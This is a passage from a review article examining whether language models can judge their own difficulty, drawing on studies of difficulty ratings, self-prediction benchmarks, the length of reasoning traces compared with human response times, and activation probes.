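In these four exams, the resemblance between models' ratings and people's experience, which was supposed to suggest self-monitoring, is modest. The models agreed more with one another than with the students, perhaps because they were all rating how hard the questions are for language models, or because they had all picked up the same beliefs about what students find hard.

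The models' actual errors help to decide between these explanations. The researchers treated the 21 models as if they were a class of students and fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each model $m$ an ability $\theta_m$ and each question $i$ a difficulty $\beta_i$, and sets the probability of a correct answer to

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m - \beta_i)}}$$

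A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the question's difficulty, and 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher. The resulting difficulties for models correlated only weakly with the difficulties for students, with rank correlations of 0.13 on the medical questions, about 0.3 on both reading sets and 0.39 on SAT mathematics. For 70% of the medical questions in the hardest third for students, more than nine in ten models answered correctly.

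GPT-4.1's ratings matched student difficulty better than these machine difficulties did on all four exams. On the medical questions, for example, its ratings correlated 0.30 with student difficulty. If GPT-4.1 had rated questions only by how hard they are for language models, its ratings should not have matched student difficulty better than the models' actual results did. Its ratings probably reflected some information about what students find hard. The comparison slightly disadvantages the machine difficulties, because when every model answers a question correctly, the results don't show how close the models came to getting it wrong.

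### Agreement with the model's own errors

*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* also checks whether each model gave higher difficulty ratings to the questions it got wrong. The average AUROC was 0.56, barely above chance. The oldest models, such as Llama 2, scored 0.50. GPT-5 was the exception, averaging 0.67 and reaching 0.73 on the Cambridge questions. The paper calls the general result "metacognitive blindness".

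That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers asked for estimates of difficulty for students. On the medical questions, difficulty for students is nearly unrelated to difficulty for models, so even a model that estimated it perfectly would have scored badly at predicting its own errors. A model might also monitor itself well but rightly leave that information out when rating difficulty for students. The SAT ratings also had only three levels (easy, medium and hard), so many pairs of a failed and a solved question received the same rating, and each such tie pulls the AUROC towards 0.5.

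GPT-5's higher score is hard to interpret for other reasons. It got only about 33 of the Cambridge questions wrong, so its 0.73 is a rough estimate. More importantly, it was given the correct answer when it rated each question. If that answer differed from the one it would have chosen, it could have rated the question as harder because of the mismatch. The mismatch would help predict GPT-5's own errors, but a model without the answer key would not have that information.

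GPT-5's ratings matched students' experience less well than GPT-4.1's did, but they matched its own errors better (0.67 against 0.57). This would be unexpected if the ratings were based only on what people find hard. They could, however, reflect knowledge of what makes questions hard for language models in general.

### Asking models about themselves

Asking a model directly how hard it will find a task is fairer. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) asked 15 models to sort groups of four multiple-choice questions from easiest to hardest for themselves. The 1,000 questions covered ten subjects, including abstract algebra, business ethics and high-school geography. Each model also answered the questions in separate sessions. Questions the model got wrong counted as harder than those it got right, and among questions with the same outcome, those on which it produced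 more tokens counted as harder.

The score was the share of pairs that the model put in the right order. Suppose it answers A, B and C correctly with 100, 200 and 300 tokens, and gets D wrong. The true order, from easiest to hardest, is A, B, C, D. If the model predicts A, D, B, C, it gets four of the six pairs right and scores 67%. Guessing gives 50%. The larger models scored about 70% and the smaller ones about 60%. GPT-4.1 reached 73%, ahead of the reasoning model o4-mini at 67%. Reasoning models as a group did no better than the others (68.3% against 68.7%).

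These results do not pass test 1 because the scores mostly reflect response length, not errors. The reasoning models answered 88% of the questions correctly. If their errors fell at random, both questions in a pair would have had the same outcome 79% of the time, and the token count would have determined their order. For the other models, which answered 80% correctly, the figure would be 68%. Predicting that a problem in abstract algebra will take more words than a question about geography does not require much self-knowledge. Ezra and colleagues also showed the models the correct answers before they sorted the questions, and did not check how well one model could sort the questions for another.

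Two other parts of the benchmark are harder to pass with general knowledge about questions. In one, models predicted which words they would list as associations with a given word. The best model, o4-mini, was right 63% of the time, and most of the others were close to chance. In the other, models predicted whether they would refuse a request. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only 32% of the time, which is worse than chance. The models' usual mistake was to predict a refusal and then answer. A model would make this mistake if it based its predictions on which requests a cautious chatbot is supposed to refuse.

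*Beyond Confidence* tested twelve models on 38 kinds of task, from naming chemical elements to moral reasoning and competitive programming. After each answer, the model rated its effort, ability, understanding and confidence from 1 to 10, along with three qualities closer to emotion, such as pleasantness. The researchers then measured how well each rating separated correct answers from wrong ones.

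Confidence was seldom the best predictor of a model's errors. Using whichever rating worked best for each model raised the AUROC by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, though some of that gain comes from choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results. Effort was most often the best, partly because models used the top of the confidence scale so freely. Of all confidence ratings, 37% were 10 out of 10, while only 6% of effort ratings were at the equivalent extreme. Effort was less useful on questions of factual knowledge, where a model either has the fact or lacks it. On those questions, with all the models pooled, ratings of ability had an AUROC of 0.86 and ratings of effort 0.68.

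These ratings pass test 1. The models rated themselves just after answering, and their ratings distinguish success from failure much better than chance. But the tasks ranged from easy to nearly impossible, so knowledge of public difficulty could account for the result.

### Another model's ratings as a control

*Beyond Confidence* measured how much a model's self-ratings improved the prediction of its errors when another model's difficulty ratings were already included. Those ratings came from Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the twelve models. It rated each problem's difficulty for a typical language model and, separately, for a college graduate.

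Their measure is McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$, which compares the log-likelihood of a prediction, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$, with that of a baseline that knows only the overall success rate:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{null}}}$$

A value of 0 means the prediction is no better than the baseline, and 0.2 counts as a very good fit. The table shows how much adding each self-rating improves the prediction on the easier half of the benchmark, averaged over the twelve models.

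| Already in the equation | Effort adds | Ability adds | Confidence adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the problem and the answer | 0.088 | 0.061 | 0.058 |
| Opus 4.7's rating of difficulty for people | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.018 |
| Opus 4.7's rating of difficulty for language models | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.010 |

Length explains little, so the self-ratings are not just a reaction to long problems. Accounting for the outsider's ratings of difficulty for language models cuts effort's contribution by about nine tenths and removes its lead over confidence. This suggests that effort had looked like the better self-assessment because it was the better rating of public difficulty. Consistent with this, the twelve models' rankings of the tasks by average effort agreed closely, scoring 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.57 for confidence.

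The second and third rows of the table show that researchers in other studies would find more than twice as much apparent self-knowledge if they controlled only for human difficulty. This is because people and models fail on different tasks.

The remaining effect is small but statistically significant for most of the models, and *Beyond Confidence* takes it as preliminary evidence that the ratings could reflect deeper monitoring. But noise in the control could produce a small effect by itself, since Opus 4.7 gave each problem a single whole number. The paper also notes that ratings from one model may not capture true difficulty. On the harder half of the benchmark, effort's contribution was no longer significant for half of the models once both of Opus 4.7's ratings were included. Ability, however, remained significant for most models under every control.

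The paper's other argument for monitoring is that larger models report less effort on the same tasks. The rank correlation between size and effort was −0.45 on the easier tasks and −0.25 on the harder ones. This suggests that models take their own ability into account, since ratings based only on the task would not change with the model. But models of different sizes may simply use the ten-point scale differently. The strongest correlation with size, −0.54, was for self-esteem, which was lower in larger models, and this probably doesn't mean that larger models think less of themselves. A lower average rating also doesn't help a model pick out the particular problems it will fail.

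*Beyond Confidence* also tested whether ratings made before an attempt could guide the decision to abstain. On the hard tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered 32% of the questions it attempted when it was given the option to decline, and 39% when it also reflected first on the effort required. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy barely changed, from 52.5% to 53.0%. Its ratings became more informative, but it seldom acted on them. These comparisons do not control for public difficulty.

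Other research supports Opus 4.7's success at predicting how other models do. Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that a language model can annotate questions with the level of each ability they demand, and that these levels predict whether other models will answer each question correctly. If a model can judge from the text alone which questions others will fail, it can presumably do the same for itself, by treating itself as one more language model.

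### Twenty models compared

The best available attempt to separate the two kinds of information compares many models on the same questions. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each of several thousand questions on facts, law, mathematics and scientific programming. In the main condition, the models answered yes or no before attempting each question. The factual questions came from a reading-comprehension test with the passages removed, so the models had to judge whether they knew the answer without the text.

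Two models can agree about which questions are harder and still give very different answers, if one answers yes to nearly everything and the other answers yes much less often. An ordinary correlation between their answers would understate this agreement. Moran and Whiting therefore assume that each model has a hidden, continuous score for how answerable a question is, and answers yes when the score passes that model's own threshold. A *tetrachoric correlation* estimates how closely two models' hidden scores agree. It is high when, in nearly all their disagreements, the model that answers yes more often is the one that answered yes.

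On the factual questions, a single shared scale accounted for about 55% of the variation in the models' judgements. The models differed mainly in where they set their thresholds. On mathematics and programming, no single scale dominated, but the method's assumptions also failed there, and Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

Sharing one scale of difficulty ratings would not count against the models if they also shared their errors, and to a large extent they do. A single scale of performance accounted for about 68% of the variation in their results on the factual questions. The questions' positions on the two scales correlated at 0.59. When the researchers kept only the questions that some models got right and others got wrong, the correlation fell to 0.23, and on several other benchmarks it fell close to zero. Some of this fall is expected, because removing the easiest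 and hardest questions lowers a correlation. But self-knowledge would be most useful on the questions that remain.

The researchers then chose a typical model for each benchmark, asked it about each question 20 times, and used the share of yes answers to predict its success. They compared this with the average judgement of all the models. They also trained a deliberately crude classifier on features such as length and the number of hedging words, both in the question and in the reasoning the model wrote while judging itself. The figures are AUROCs.

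| Benchmark | Model | Its own judgement | Average of all models | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Mixed knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Scientific programming | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Olympiad mathematics | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Facts | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
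| Facts | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The crowd predicted each model's success better than the model itself did, except for GPT-4o on mixed knowledge, where the two were level. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a model's own estimate to decide when to trust it. It is weaker evidence that a model lacks private information about itself, because averaging over many models reduces noise. A model could have such information and still predict less accurately than a crowd that is much better at judging difficulty. The classifier also has an advantage, since it was trained on the model's past successes and failures. On the legal questions, it shows that the text contained useful information that Gemini Flash's yes-or-no answer did not reflect, but much of that information was already in the question, which alone gave an AUROC of 0.66.

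Moran and Whiting's *pairwise calibration* is a better test. For two models, A and B, it looks at the questions where one says it can succeed and the other says it can't, and checks whether the confident one does in fact do better. Let $c_A$ be A's yes-or-no judgement on a question and $p_A$ whether it succeeds, both coded as 1 or 0, and likewise for B. The researchers use a rank correlation between the difference in confidence and the difference in performance. The logic is easiest to see with a covariance, which expands into

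$$\operatorname{cov}(c_A - c_B,\, p_A - p_B) = \big[\operatorname{cov}(c_A, p_A) + \operatorname{cov}(c_B, p_B)\big] - \big[\operatorname{cov}(c_A, p_B) + \operatorname{cov}(c_B, p_A)\big]$$

The first bracket measures how well each model predicts its own success, and the second how well each predicts the other's. If both models' predictions reflect only public difficulty, and do so equally well, the brackets cancel. A positive result means that each model has some advantage in predicting itself, which is what test 2 is meant to detect.

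The average rank correlation was tiny but larger than chance, at 0.037 on the factual questions and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics. To see how large the correlations could have been, the researchers shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping each model's confidence paired with its own result. This preserved how well each model predicted its own success but removed anything the models had in common. The correlations were then clearly higher, so most of the information in a model's judgement about its own success applied equally to the other models.

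Even the small remaining effect may not reflect self-knowledge. A model that fails every question and always predicts failure will look well calibrated next to a reasonably accurate model that often predicts success, even though the first model cannot tell which questions are hard. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the effect disappeared on all but one benchmark.

The exception was a set of mathematics problems, where the average correlation was 0.072 and persisted among models of equal accuracy. Nearly all of the effect came from pairs of one reasoning and one non-reasoning model, and pairs of two reasoning models showed no significant effect. The reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could, and then reported the outcome.

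Moran and Whiting discount this evidence because they are looking for an ability to judge one's capabilities "without exercising those capabilities". Others need not accept that restriction. A student who tries the first few lines of a proof before deciding whether to attempt it learns something about their chances, and so does a model that starts a task in the same way. That is enough for functional metacognition, but not for algorithmic metacognition, because the information comes from doing the task.

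A more serious limitation of the study is that a yes-or-no answer loses most of the detail in a graded judgement. If a model had a weak sense of its own particular strengths, it would seldom change a yes to a no, so the pairwise comparison would miss it. The small contribution that survives the controls in *Beyond Confidence*, which used ten-point ratings given after the answer, could be a trace of such a sense, but it could equally be noise in the control. So far, difficulty ratings and yes-or-no forecasts usually pass test 1, but nobody has shown convincingly that they pass test 2 unless the model has first attempted the task.

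### Estimates of overall ability

A model can also be wrong about how much it knows in total. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as monthly inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. One version of each question asked for the value, and another paired every candidate answer with a claim either to know it or to be guessing. GPT-5 answered 76% of the facts correctly but claimed to know only 38%. It got 61% right among the facts it said it did not know, compared with about 27% expected from guessing.

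This mainly reflects poor calibration rather than poor self-knowledge. GPT-5 was fairly good at separating the facts it got right from those it got wrong, but it set its threshold for "know" much too high. If the three percentages describe the same set of facts, those that GPT-5 disclaimed but still got right make up 0.62 × 0.61, or about 38%, of the total. The remaining correct answers, another 38%, account for almost everything it claimed to know, so its claims of knowledge were almost always right. The disclaimed facts included nearly all of its wrong answers and half of its correct ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.75.

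It may not have done so by monitoring its memory, because some months and some companies get far more coverage than others, and Nie's figures do not control for that. The claims also seem to depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt told models to answer as of some past date, most of their claims to prior knowledge disappeared, although their accuracy stayed the same.

The most recent models seem unable even to identify exactly which models they are. *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, December 5, 2026) reports some quick experiments on the latest Claude and OpenAI models. Without the hidden instructions that normally tell a chatbot its name, the models identified their family but not their version, or whether they were the small or the large model in the range. When asked to estimate their own score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks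 into one number, recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates.

Letting the models search the web and run code to test themselves barely helped. Most of the changes they made came from working out when their training data ended and concluding that they must have been released later. Variengien points out that these models have gone through millions of training episodes on very hard tasks, yet appear not to remember what this revealed about them. Their beliefs about themselves may come largely from what people wrote about earlier models.

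A model can badly misjudge its general level and still predict which questions it is likely to fail. But if its ratings of particular tasks also draw on descriptions of earlier models, they should be least accurate on the tasks where models have improved most since those descriptions were written. A new model would rate those tasks as hard and then solve them. The item-by-item comparisons by Moran and Whiting and in *Beyond Confidence* used models from before Fable 5.2, so they can't show whether this happens in the current generation.

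## Length of reasoning as a measure of effort

Reasoning models write a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the chain is longer for some problems than for others. Researchers count the tokens in this chain, called the *trace*, and compare the count with how long people spend on the same problem. They use tokens rather than time for the model because its speed depends mostly on the hardware, as MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains. Each token takes one run of the network, so the count is a rough measure of computation.

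The length of a reasoning trace reflects what a model does while solving a problem, whereas a difficulty rating is its answer to a question about the problem. If a model wrote more because it had detected that an attempt was going badly, length would be an example of control guided by monitoring, like the extra time students spent studying items they had judged to be hard. But length can also vary for reasons unrelated to monitoring.

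### The cost-of-thinking study

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave people and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 the same problems, which were of seven kinds: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive reasoning about short stories, and ARC puzzles, which require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Arthur (2026) notes in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* that their results also held for five other open-weight models.

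Within each kind of problem, the items that took people longer also tended to get longer traces. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reports correlations from 0.34 to 0.89, and *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the average as 0.57. Squaring 0.57 gives 0.32, so human response time accounts for about a third of the variation in trace length in a typical task. Across the seven kinds, average trace length and average human time correlated at 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from only seven points, and they range from arithmetic to ARC puzzles, where transforming a whole grid would take anyone longer than adding two numbers.

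These correlations compare models with people, so they concern public difficulty. They don't show whether a model writes more on the particular problems it is likely to fail. De Varda and colleagues also don't claim that people and models share a mechanism. When the psychologist Marin Dujmović objected that similar behaviour is not evidence of a shared mechanism, they replied that the match was worth explaining in its own right.

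### More steps, longer traces

The simplest explanation is that some problems take more steps. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, define a problem's complexity as the number of elementary steps in its shortest correct solution. To vary this number and little else, they wrote 40 questions in 30 versions each. One question gives a small matrix and a rule for updating it. Version 1 asks for the matrix after one update, and version 30 asks for it after thirty.

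For most models, traces grew fairly steadily with the number of steps. This requires no judgement of difficulty, because the model writes out one update after another until it has done the required number. If each update takes a model 40 tokens and a person 20 seconds, tokens and seconds will correlate perfectly across the thirty versions, even if every update is trivial.

Longer traces will also go with more errors. Suppose the model gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and needs every step to be right. Its accuracy on $n$ steps is then

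$$A(n) = 0.99^{n}$$

which is 99% for one step and 74% for thirty. Trace length would pass test 1 in this case, since it tracks the model's own errors, but the number of steps would explain all of it.

Hu and Wang's arithmetic results fit this explanation. They compared easier and harder problems in four ways: addition against subtraction, no carrying against carrying, two numbers against three, and one digit against two. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the harder version had longer traces on average. As Hu and Wang argue, this is evidence against the idea that models are merely verbose by habit. But carrying, a third number and a second digit all add steps, which could explain the longer traces in those comparisons.

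### Effort settings

GPT-OSS, a pair of open-weight reasoning models from OpenAI, lets users choose low, medium or high reasoning effort. Hu and Wang used this setting to test whether the correlation between reasoning length and human response times changes when a model reasons more or less. They tested both models on six of the seven kinds of problem, leaving out the ARC puzzles. The correlations within each kind ranged from 0.24 to 0.91 and hardly differed between settings. Across the six kinds, the correlation was about 0.89 at every setting.

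Hu and Wang conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its reasoning over problems, and that the effort setting only caps the amount. They call this a "compiled" account, as opposed to an "online" one, in which the model would adjust its effort as it works.

Their data don't establish this conclusion. The setting barely changed how much the models wrote, and on arithmetic the traces were about equally long at low and high effort. Hu and Wang themselves point out that an unchanged correlation is uninformative if the manipulation failed. Their statistical tests were also inconclusive. The Bayes factors of about 0.42 mean that the results were roughly 2.4 times as probable if the setting made no difference to the match as if it did, which is below the usual threshold of 3 for moderate evidence.

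The correlation could also have stayed the same if the setting had worked perfectly. Suppose high effort multiplied the length $C$ of every trace by the same number $k$. The researchers correlate logarithms, so

$$\operatorname{Corr}(\log kC,\ \log RT) = \operatorname{Corr}(\log k + \log C,\ \log RT) = \operatorname{Corr}(\log C,\ \log RT)$$

where $RT$ is human response time. A model could write twice as much on every problem without changing the correlation at all.

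A rule fixed by training can still respond to events, just as a thermostat follows a fixed rule but heats a room according to its temperature. Training might likewise teach a model to keep reasoning for as long as its candidate answers disagree, and the length of each trace would then depend on how that attempt went. Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which models trained to imitate a reasoning model's traces matched human times less well than the original model did, with an average correlation of 0.34 against 0.64. This suggests that the kind of training matters, but not that the model ignores how an attempt is going.

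The setting has larger effects on other tasks. On questions about social bias, *BiasTrace* (2026) found that the larger GPT-OSS model averaged 24 reasoning tokens at low effort and 86 at medium. The median at low effort was zero, so the model skipped reasoning on at least half the questions, but not all. A simple upper limit would shorten only the long traces. *Medmarks* (2026) reports better results at higher effort on medical questions, and *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) reports the same on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Most of Hu and Wang's problems may have been too easy for the setting to matter.

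### Registering difficulty and allocating further work

Two people can agree about which problems are hard and still differ in when they give up. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) separates *difficulty registration* from *deliberation allocation*. Difficulty registration is spending more time on harder problems. Deliberation allocation is how a person or model distributes further work once a problem has turned out to be hard. The correlations that de Varda and colleagues report concern only registration.

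Wang reanalysed their data on three tasks. On the ARC puzzles, the reasoning models' traces followed human times only loosely, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. Their failed traces were much longer than their successful ones. Hard puzzles could produce this difference by themselves, since they take longer and also lead to more failures, so Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle. In simplified form, the equation is

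$$\log t = \alpha + \beta c + \gamma_{\text{item}}$$

where $t$ is the time or the number of tokens, $c$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $\gamma_{\text{item}}$ is a separate constant for each puzzle. If $\beta$ is positive, successful attempts last longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle. The table converts the estimates of $\beta$ into percentages, with people and models analysed separately.

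| Task | People's successes, compared with their failures | Models' successes, compared with their failures |
|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | 27% longer | 21% shorter |
| Intuitive reasoning | 11% longer (not significant) | 28% shorter |
| Relational reasoning | 52% longer | 36% longer |

Relational reasoning is the exception. When Wang analysed people and models together on the problems given to both, the models' reasoning on this task was also shorter when they answered correctly. But each model made only five to eight errors on the task, too few for a firm conclusion.

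People's quick failures on the ARC puzzles look like giving up. Among failed attempts, the fastest quarter had a median of 16 edits to the grid, and the slowest quarter had 79. Some people stopped early, and others worked hard and still failed. Giving up can be a sign of good monitoring, if the person has correctly judged that more work won't help, or of boredom. The data don't identify the participants, so a few careless people could account for part of the pattern.

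For the models, the comparison is a promising form of test 2. It holds public difficulty constant without relying on noisy human ratings, because every attempt is at the same puzzle. Even so, a model's trace tended to be longer when that model failed, which suggests that length partly reflects how difficult the puzzle was for that model. The main weakness is that the data contain only one trace per model for each puzzle, so the comparison is between different models. A weak model that writes a lot could produce the same pattern. Wang's full equation includes a term for each agent to allow for this.

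### Why failed attempts run long

Models may write longer traces when they fail because they notice trouble and keep working, or because they can't tell when to stop. On the ARC puzzles, the wording seems to favour the first explanation, since failed traces contained more expressions such as "wait" and "actually" than successful traces of the same length. On relational reasoning, however, failed traces contained more repetition, which looks more like being stuck. DeepSeek-V3, a model without a separate reasoning stage, also wrote longer answers when it got these problems wrong, so the pattern is not specific to reasoning models.

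A model's failed attempts can also be long even if it never judges its progress. Someone looking for lost keys stops when they find them, so the longest searches are the ones that fail. Likewise, a model that stops when it finds an answer that seems to fit the problem will write most when it finds none. It has to check candidate answers as part of the task, but it doesn't have to estimate its chances of success.

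Even a model that estimated its chances perfectly might persist. Let $V(s_t)$ be the expected value of stopping now and giving the best answer available, and let $\kappa$ be the cost of one more unit of work. According to a standard account of rational deliberation, which Wang adopts, it is worth continuing when

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) \mid s_t\right] > \kappa$$

Suppose more work would raise the chance of success from 40% to 45%. A person should stop if the time is worth more to them than that gain, but a model trained with a reward for correct answers and no penalty for using more tokens should continue, even if it usually fails.

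People seem to adjust how long they think to how much further thought would help. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied more than 12 million games and found that players thought longer in positions where extra computation was more useful. The relationship was closer among stronger players.

Wang proposes an experiment that would measure the same thing in models. Researchers would randomly assign different token budgets to repeated runs of the same model on the same problem, and record how accuracy changes with the budget. If accuracy kept rising, long traces would be worthwhile on average, even though many end in failure. If accuracy levelled off before the point where the model would stop without a limit, the extra reasoning would be wasted. A model that monitored its progress should stop early on the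 problems where accuracy levels off early.

Most evidence on *overthinking* (reasoning for longer than is useful) lacks this randomisation. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) sampled the model repeatedly on the same problems and found that accuracy rose with trace length up to a point and then fell. The model also often kept checking answers that were already correct. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that errors in tasks about what other people believe were concentrated among the longest responses, especially in the most complex of three benchmarks. But a model may write a long trace because an attempt is already failing, so these results don't prove that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

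Models may also reason too little. In a passage quoted in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, Apple researchers reported in 2025 that reasoning traces grew as puzzles became more complex, but began to shrink near the point where accuracy collapsed, even though, by their account, the models had room to continue. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* disputes that there was room in the case of one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs. The shortest solution for $n$ disks has $2^n - 1$ moves, so 15 disks need 32,767. According to the comment, the full answers exceeded the models' output limits, and their responses included statements to that effect. Stopping early would be sensible in that case, and might even show that the models have some knowledge of their own limits.

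### Where length and human difficulty come apart

Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 used 1,197 tokens on a question about squaring and only 817 on one that required summing and then squaring. The second question contains the first, so it should need more steps. But DeepSeek-R1 was less accurate on the squaring question, at 38% against 50%, so the length of its reasoning may have correctly reflected how hard each question was for the model. The gap in accuracy may be only one answer, though, because Zhang and colleagues took eight samples per question in their main tests, and three and four correct answers out of eight would give these percentages.

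In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with mazes. They trained a small model from scratch to write out the steps of a search algorithm, so they knew exactly how many steps each maze required. Trace length roughly followed the number of steps on new mazes of the kind used in training, but on some other kinds, length and step count were unrelated. On grids without walls, the model solved only 5 of 100 problems and sometimes wrote until it reached its limit of about 32,000 tokens. Palod and colleagues conclude that length reflects how far a problem is from the training data. Grids without walls are trivial for people but were extremely hard for this model, so here too long traces went with failure. The model had learned only to imitate traces, and it was far smaller than commercial reasoning models.

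In mathematics, the match with human difficulty is weaker for the hardest problems. In *How Hard is Math?*, Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026) had six models solve problems from school competitions, olympiads and the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. On the school and olympiad problems, several measures taken from the models' solutions correlated moderately with the difficulty levels assigned by experts. On 360 Putnam problems, solution length had a correlation below 0.10 with difficulty level, while human competitors' scores had a correlation of 0.80.

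The Putnam problems covered only three difficulty levels, which tends to lower correlations, but the human scores show that a strong correlation was still possible. A better explanation is that the models' accuracy was about the same at all three levels, so the levels did not reflect what was hard for these models and there was little reason for length to follow them. The models were also older, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and don't produce a separate reasoning trace. Helzerman and colleagues mention that length could also come to match human difficulty through training data, because people write longer solutions to harder problems and models may have learned to do the same.

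Questions about pseudowords, invented words that follow a language's spelling patterns, give a model hardly any steps to write out. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) gave models two experiments that other researchers had run with Italian speakers. The models had to choose which of two options was closer in meaning to a given word, real or invented, such as whether "enfi" or "mavinchi" is closer to *alcolismo* (alcoholism). DeepSeek-R1's token counts had no reliable relationship with human response times. The token counts of OpenAI's o4-mini correlated significantly with response times in one of four tests, with a correlation of 0.28.

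If no relationship exists and the eight tests across the two models are independent, the chance of at least one such result is roughly one in three. But each test used only 50 items, so a correlation had to be about 0.28 to count as significant, and the experiment could easily have missed a weaker one. The result is consistent with the idea that length mainly reflects the number of steps, but it doesn't confirm it.

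### Separating steps from difficulty

Arthur's experiment comes closer to separating the two. Participants read the beginning and end of a short story and chose the better of two explanations for what happened in between. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The better explanation is that Alec's phone rang during a performance. Every problem has the same form, and the two explanations differ in length by at most one word.

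Arthur tested 120 people on 160 such problems and controlled for problem length, since longer problems take longer to read. Trace length correlated with human response time in seven reasoning models, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.55. Single traces are noisy, and averaging 25 runs of the smaller GPT-OSS model at a recommended setting raised its correlation from 0.41 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.20 without a separate reasoning stage, which was not significantly different from DeepSeek-R1's 0.33.

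A difference in the number of required steps is a less natural explanation here. Arthur argues that the model has no shortcut for telling which problems are hard, and so has to search. But the length of that search could be a by-product of answering, and need not depend on any judgement about the search. If two explanations are almost equally plausible, a model may go back and forth between them for longer, much as people take longer to choose between two patches of dots that are equally hard to judge.

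A fuller test would vary the number of steps and the difficulty of each step independently. It would include long but trivial problems, such as adding 1 thirty times, and short ones that depend on a single insight. Researchers could then fit

$$\log L = a + b \log n + cP + dF$$

where $L$ is trace length, $n$ is the number of steps in the shortest solution, $P$ is the share of people who fail the problem and $F$ is the model's own failure rate. They should measure $F$ on separate runs, since otherwise a search that runs long because it fails would inflate $d$. If $d$ were zero, steps and public difficulty would be enough to explain length. If $d$ were positive, length would carry information about the model's own difficulty. Testing two models with different strengths would show whether each one's traces follow its own failures more closely than the other's.

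A positive $d$ could still come from unfocused reasoning. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) map the claims in reasoning traces and the deductions that connect them, and show one model solving the same puzzle once in a focused way and once diffusely. Such maps could help researchers see whether the extra tokens a model uses on a problem it often fails go into checking doubtful steps or repeating earlier reasoning. Checking would be better evidence of monitoring, especially if the model mostly checked the steps that were wrong.

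## Difficulty signals inside the network

Researchers can also look for signs of difficulty in a model's activations before it writes anything. They do this with a *probe*, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property from the activations. If the activations encode an estimate of how hard a task is for the model, a probe might detect it even when the model's ratings don't reflect it.

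### How a difficulty probe works

Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, give a typical recipe. They take problems that already have difficulty labels, run the model on each one, and save the activations at the last token of the problem as a list of numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

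$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b$$

If the list were only (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (1, 0.5, 2) and $b = 3$, the predicted difficulty $\hat{y}$ would be 2 − 0.5 + 1 + 3 = 5.5. Training sets the weights and $b$ to minimize the average squared error. The weights also define a direction in activation space that researchers can use for steering.

Real lists of activations contain thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on only a few hundred problems can fit almost any labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore test it on problems they left out of training. They also have to choose the layer carefully. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) examined a competition's baseline probe, with a reported accuracy of 58.4%, in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*. Its accuracy averaged 50.1% over all layers, about chance, and was 55.2% when the layer was chosen on separate data.

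A good score on new problems shows that a simple calculation can recover the label from the activations, but not that the rest of the network uses that information. A model can also use a property that has nothing to do with itself. For example, the language of a question is easy to read from the activations and affects the answer, but both language and public difficulty are facts about the question.

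Probing alone can't settle most of the five tests. If a probe is trained to predict the model's own failures, a good score shows that the model's internal state contains the information needed for test 1, and with the right control it can show the same for test 2. But the probe makes the prediction, and the model may never make a similar one. Test 3 requires choices, test 4 requires a change to the internal state, and test 5 requires evidence of a separate process. Researchers use concept injection and neurofeedback to study the separate question of whether a model can report the information a probe detects.

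### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

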